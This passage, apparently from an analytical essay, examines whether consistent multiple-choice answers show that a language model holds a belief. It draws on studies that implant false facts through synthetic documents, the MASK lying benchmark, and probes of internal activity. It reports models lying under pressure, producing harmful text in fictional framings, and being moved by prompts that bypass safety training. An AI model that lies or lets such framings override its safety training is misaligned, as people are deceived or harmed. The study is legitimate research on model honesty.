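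They then asked questions that never mentioned the fact. For the cake example, they asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial kitchens in one question and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget in another. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and they left out ambiguous answers. Both the prompt and the documents changed the model's answers to these indirect questions. Direct editing mostly failed, and often changed the model's answers about one consequence of the fact but not the others.

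In another experiment, more relevant to distractor tests, they kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse the documents were. More diversity made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect ones. Two models can therefore do about equally well on direct questions about a fact even though only one of them uses it in further reasoning. TrustScore uses only direct questions, so it would probably not detect this difference.

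Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. They generated the documents from descriptions that included some of the fact's implications, and a more diverse set of documents is more likely to state the implication that a question tests. The model could then recall that implication without inferring it.

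The same problem affects ordinary facts. A model that believes Solomon built the first temple should answer "no" when asked whether that temple was standing when his father David became king. But that answer may also have been in its training data, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model inferred it. A wrong answer is better evidence that the model hasn't connected the two facts.

### What a model says and what it does

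A model's stated belief is what it answers when asked directly, and its revealed belief is what its choices imply it takes to be true. Slocum and colleagues tested for revealed beliefs by giving the model practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven. If a model says cakes should bake at 350°F but programs the oven to bake them at 450°F, its stated and revealed beliefs conflict.

They found such a conflict in a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance would make the force eight times weaker instead of four. The model used this law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false. A multiple-choice question with the correct law and some alternatives would add a third result, but it wouldn't show which of the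 first two reflected the model's belief.

In a distractor test, the model's choice of letter is better treated as another stated belief than as an action, because nothing else depends on it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that there is no clear line between acting and speaking for a model that only converses. If such a model contradicts itself, there is no separate behaviour to show which statement it believes. The three authors suggest that models working as agents, for example on software, offer better evidence because their actions can conflict with what they say.

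Inferring a belief from an action also requires an assumption about goals. When people carry umbrellas, we infer that they expect rain, because we assume they want to stay dry. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. We can often safely guess that an animal is driven by hunger or fear, but a language model's desire is much less certain. In a consistency test, we assume that the model is trying to pick the true answer. If it is instead trying to comply with its prompt, its choices show only what it takes the prompt to require.

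In a follow-up to the honey experiment, the same researcher tried to get around this by setting the false belief against another goal. The new claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the test questions came from imaginary users who were about to drink it. A model that believed the claim should recommend the bleach, while one that was pretending should refuse, because its developers had trained it to avoid harm.

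In the experiment, neither the trained model nor the prompted ones scored highly, so the test didn't separate belief from pretence. The trained model had probably not absorbed the claim, since it also did badly on two of the ordinary tests. The author later found that another model, DeepSeek's R1, would produce harmful text in a scenario that it described as fictional, so the prospect of harm doesn't reliably stop a model from role-playing either.

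### Checking for a belief before calling an answer a lie

A researcher has to know what a model believes before they can tell whether it lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares three things for each of 1,500 examples: the model's belief $B$, its statement under pressure $S$, and the truth $T$. If $B\ne T$, the model is inaccurate. If $S\ne B$, it counts as lying, because a false statement would mislead somebody in every scenario. A model that sincerely gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest.

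They establish the model's belief by asking it a neutral question three times. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions about it. The model answers in free text rather than multiple choice, and another language model matches the answers to the claim. If the answers conflict or show no knowledge, they treat the model as having "no belief" on the matter, so its statements under pressure can't count as lies.

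This check has few questions, so a model that answered yes or no at random would still give five matching answers about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). For numerical claims, the check consists only of the three repetitions, so a model that made the same guess each time would pass. The model also doesn't have to reject any alternatives, so adding distractors could make the check stricter. But the indirect questions test whether the belief extends beyond one wording, which TrustScore doesn't do.

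In Ren and colleagues' results, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. To validate their labels, they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. They also found that larger models passed the belief check more often, and they take this as support for attributing beliefs to models. But larger models can also be more consistent when they merely repeat an answer, so this trend alone doesn't show that they believe what they say.

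Smith and colleagues doubt that many of these apparent lies are real lies. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, and a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying. When asked who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The belief that Ren and colleagues measured with a neutral question may have been real, but it doesn't show how the model understood the scenario.

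### Beliefs that change with the prompt

MASK assumes that a belief measured in a neutral conversation persists when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues argue that it may not. They gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. Gemini sometimes dropped it when given strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or prompts like those people use to bypass a model's safety training.

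Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, and that Gemini wasn't just following instructions. They point out that the effect disappeared when they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen or a much less plausible character. In the MASK scenarios, too, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Their conclusion is plausible, since a model has little evidence of its identity apart from its training and its prompt. But the comparison doesn't fully rule out obedience, because an instruction to pretend, unlike a flat statement, allows for the pretence to end.

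On either reading, a distractor test would give conflicting results. If Gemini were asked which company's model it is and given several names to choose from, it would probably choose Google's in an ordinary conversation and Qwen's after that system prompt. It could pass all ten rounds in both cases. Each score would show that the answer is stable in one context, but not that the model holds the belief in every context.

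TrustScore's prompt is a context too, with its own sample questions and answers. An examiner can repeat the test with different samples, with no samples, and with system prompts that assign ordinary roles such as teacher or travel agent. None of these prompts should contain evidence about the answer. If the model keeps its original response under all of them, the result is less likely to depend on one prompt.

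### How much behaviour is enough?

Whether stable answers amount to belief depends partly on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, having a belief doesn't require a hidden fact behind the behaviour. If a model reliably picks Solomon as the builder of the temple, it is useful to say the model believes Solomon built it, much as a programmer might say that an assistant "thinks" the project uses a different tool.

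This gives behaviourists a reasonable case for calling a stable answer a belief in a modest sense. But under the intentional stance, a distractor test is also a weak basis for attributing belief, because it supports predictions about further multiple-choice questions, whereas people normally attribute beliefs to predict conversation, inference and action as well. The content of the belief may also be vague. Smith and colleagues give the example of people who believe they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a model's choice of Solomon doesn't show whether it believes that he ordered the temple, paid for it or designed it.

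Levinstein and Herrmann are more sceptical of behavioural evidence, and raise two objections that also apply to distractor tests. The first is that a language model only produces text. If people keep buying shares, we can infer that they expect the price to rise, even if they never say so, but Levinstein and Herrmann think text alone is too narrow a basis for the same kind of inference. The second is that no prompt can take the model outside the conversation to find out what it "really" thinks, because every prompt is part of what the model responds to.

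They leave open the possibility that models have beliefs. They reject two well-known arguments against it, because tracking the truth can help a system with other tasks, including predicting text. Whether a given model tracks the truth is mostly an empirical question. Their objection about narrow behaviour has weakened somewhat since 2023, because models now operate software and carry out long tasks. Their objection about prompts still applies to an agent, because it also receives its instructions and information about its surroundings as input.

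Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents its content, so behaviour alone can't be enough. Smith and colleagues describe a program that looks up every reply in an enormous table, an idea they trace to the philosopher Ned Block. If the table contained the right replies, the program could pass any distractor, paraphrase or entailment test. Someone who took the intentional stance might find it useful to attribute beliefs to the program, but a representationalist would find no representation of Solomon or the temple inside it.

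Researchers can examine a real model's internal activity, but the results are also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones from the activity they produce in the model. Their study used multiple choice most heavily here. They built the training statements from multiple-choice questions, then paired each test question with the implanted answer and with the true one. They counted an implanted belief only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the true answer false.

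Facts implanted by documents mostly passed, but so did facts that the researchers had only stated in a prompt, which the model readily abandoned when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to find a difference, identified most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. Even when the probe finds a difference, that doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents used unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have responded to traces of that style.

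Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while the model produced text that relied on a false claim. These words appeared more than usual in the original model, but in the model trained to accept tagged claims, false claims looked much like true ones by this measure. This supports the view that the trained model believes the claims rather than merely complying. However, they fitted the lens to the original model, and training may have changed how the new one represents falsehood.

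Norms of coherence may not apply to language models at all. A person who believes two contradictory things is irrational and can be criticised for it, but a lookup table with contradictory entries isn't irrational, because it was never committed to either of them. A switch from Solomon to Hatta could therefore be a believer's failure to be coherent, or a sign that there was no belief to begin with. Ren and colleagues choose the second reading when they label inconsistent answers "no belief". Dies and colleagues' graded measure also allows for a model that has a belief that is easy to dislodge.

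### From a preferred string to a belief

The table arranges these claims from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What a distractor test provides |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers this string to those three | One set of options, shown in several orders | All of it |
| It prefers this answer, whatever the wording | Reworded options and control questions | All of it, if the examiner adds the controls |
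| It prefers this answer to any serious rival | Distractors that the model finds plausible, including the correct answer if the response is false | All of it, if the distractors are strong enough |
| It gives this answer however one asks | Paraphrased questions and free answers | Nothing while the question stays the same |
| It draws conclusions from the answer | Questions about consequences that it is unlikely to have memorised | Nothing |
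| It acts on the answer | Tasks in which the fact matters but nobody asks about it | Nothing |
| It isn't just going along with the prompt | Varied contexts, a request to drop any pretence, sustained challenge, and no training on the tests | A part, if the examiner repeats it in each context |
| It believes the answer | All the evidence above and, for a representationalist, a matching internal state | A small part |

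A model that keeps choosing Solomon when the other options are Gopala III, Mohammad Hatta and Alexander the Great has met only the first of these standards, and only if it does so with the options in several orders. A model can also meet a later standard without meeting the earlier ones. For example, the model with the false law of gravity used it in calculations but rejected it in a text, so an examiner has to test each claim separately.
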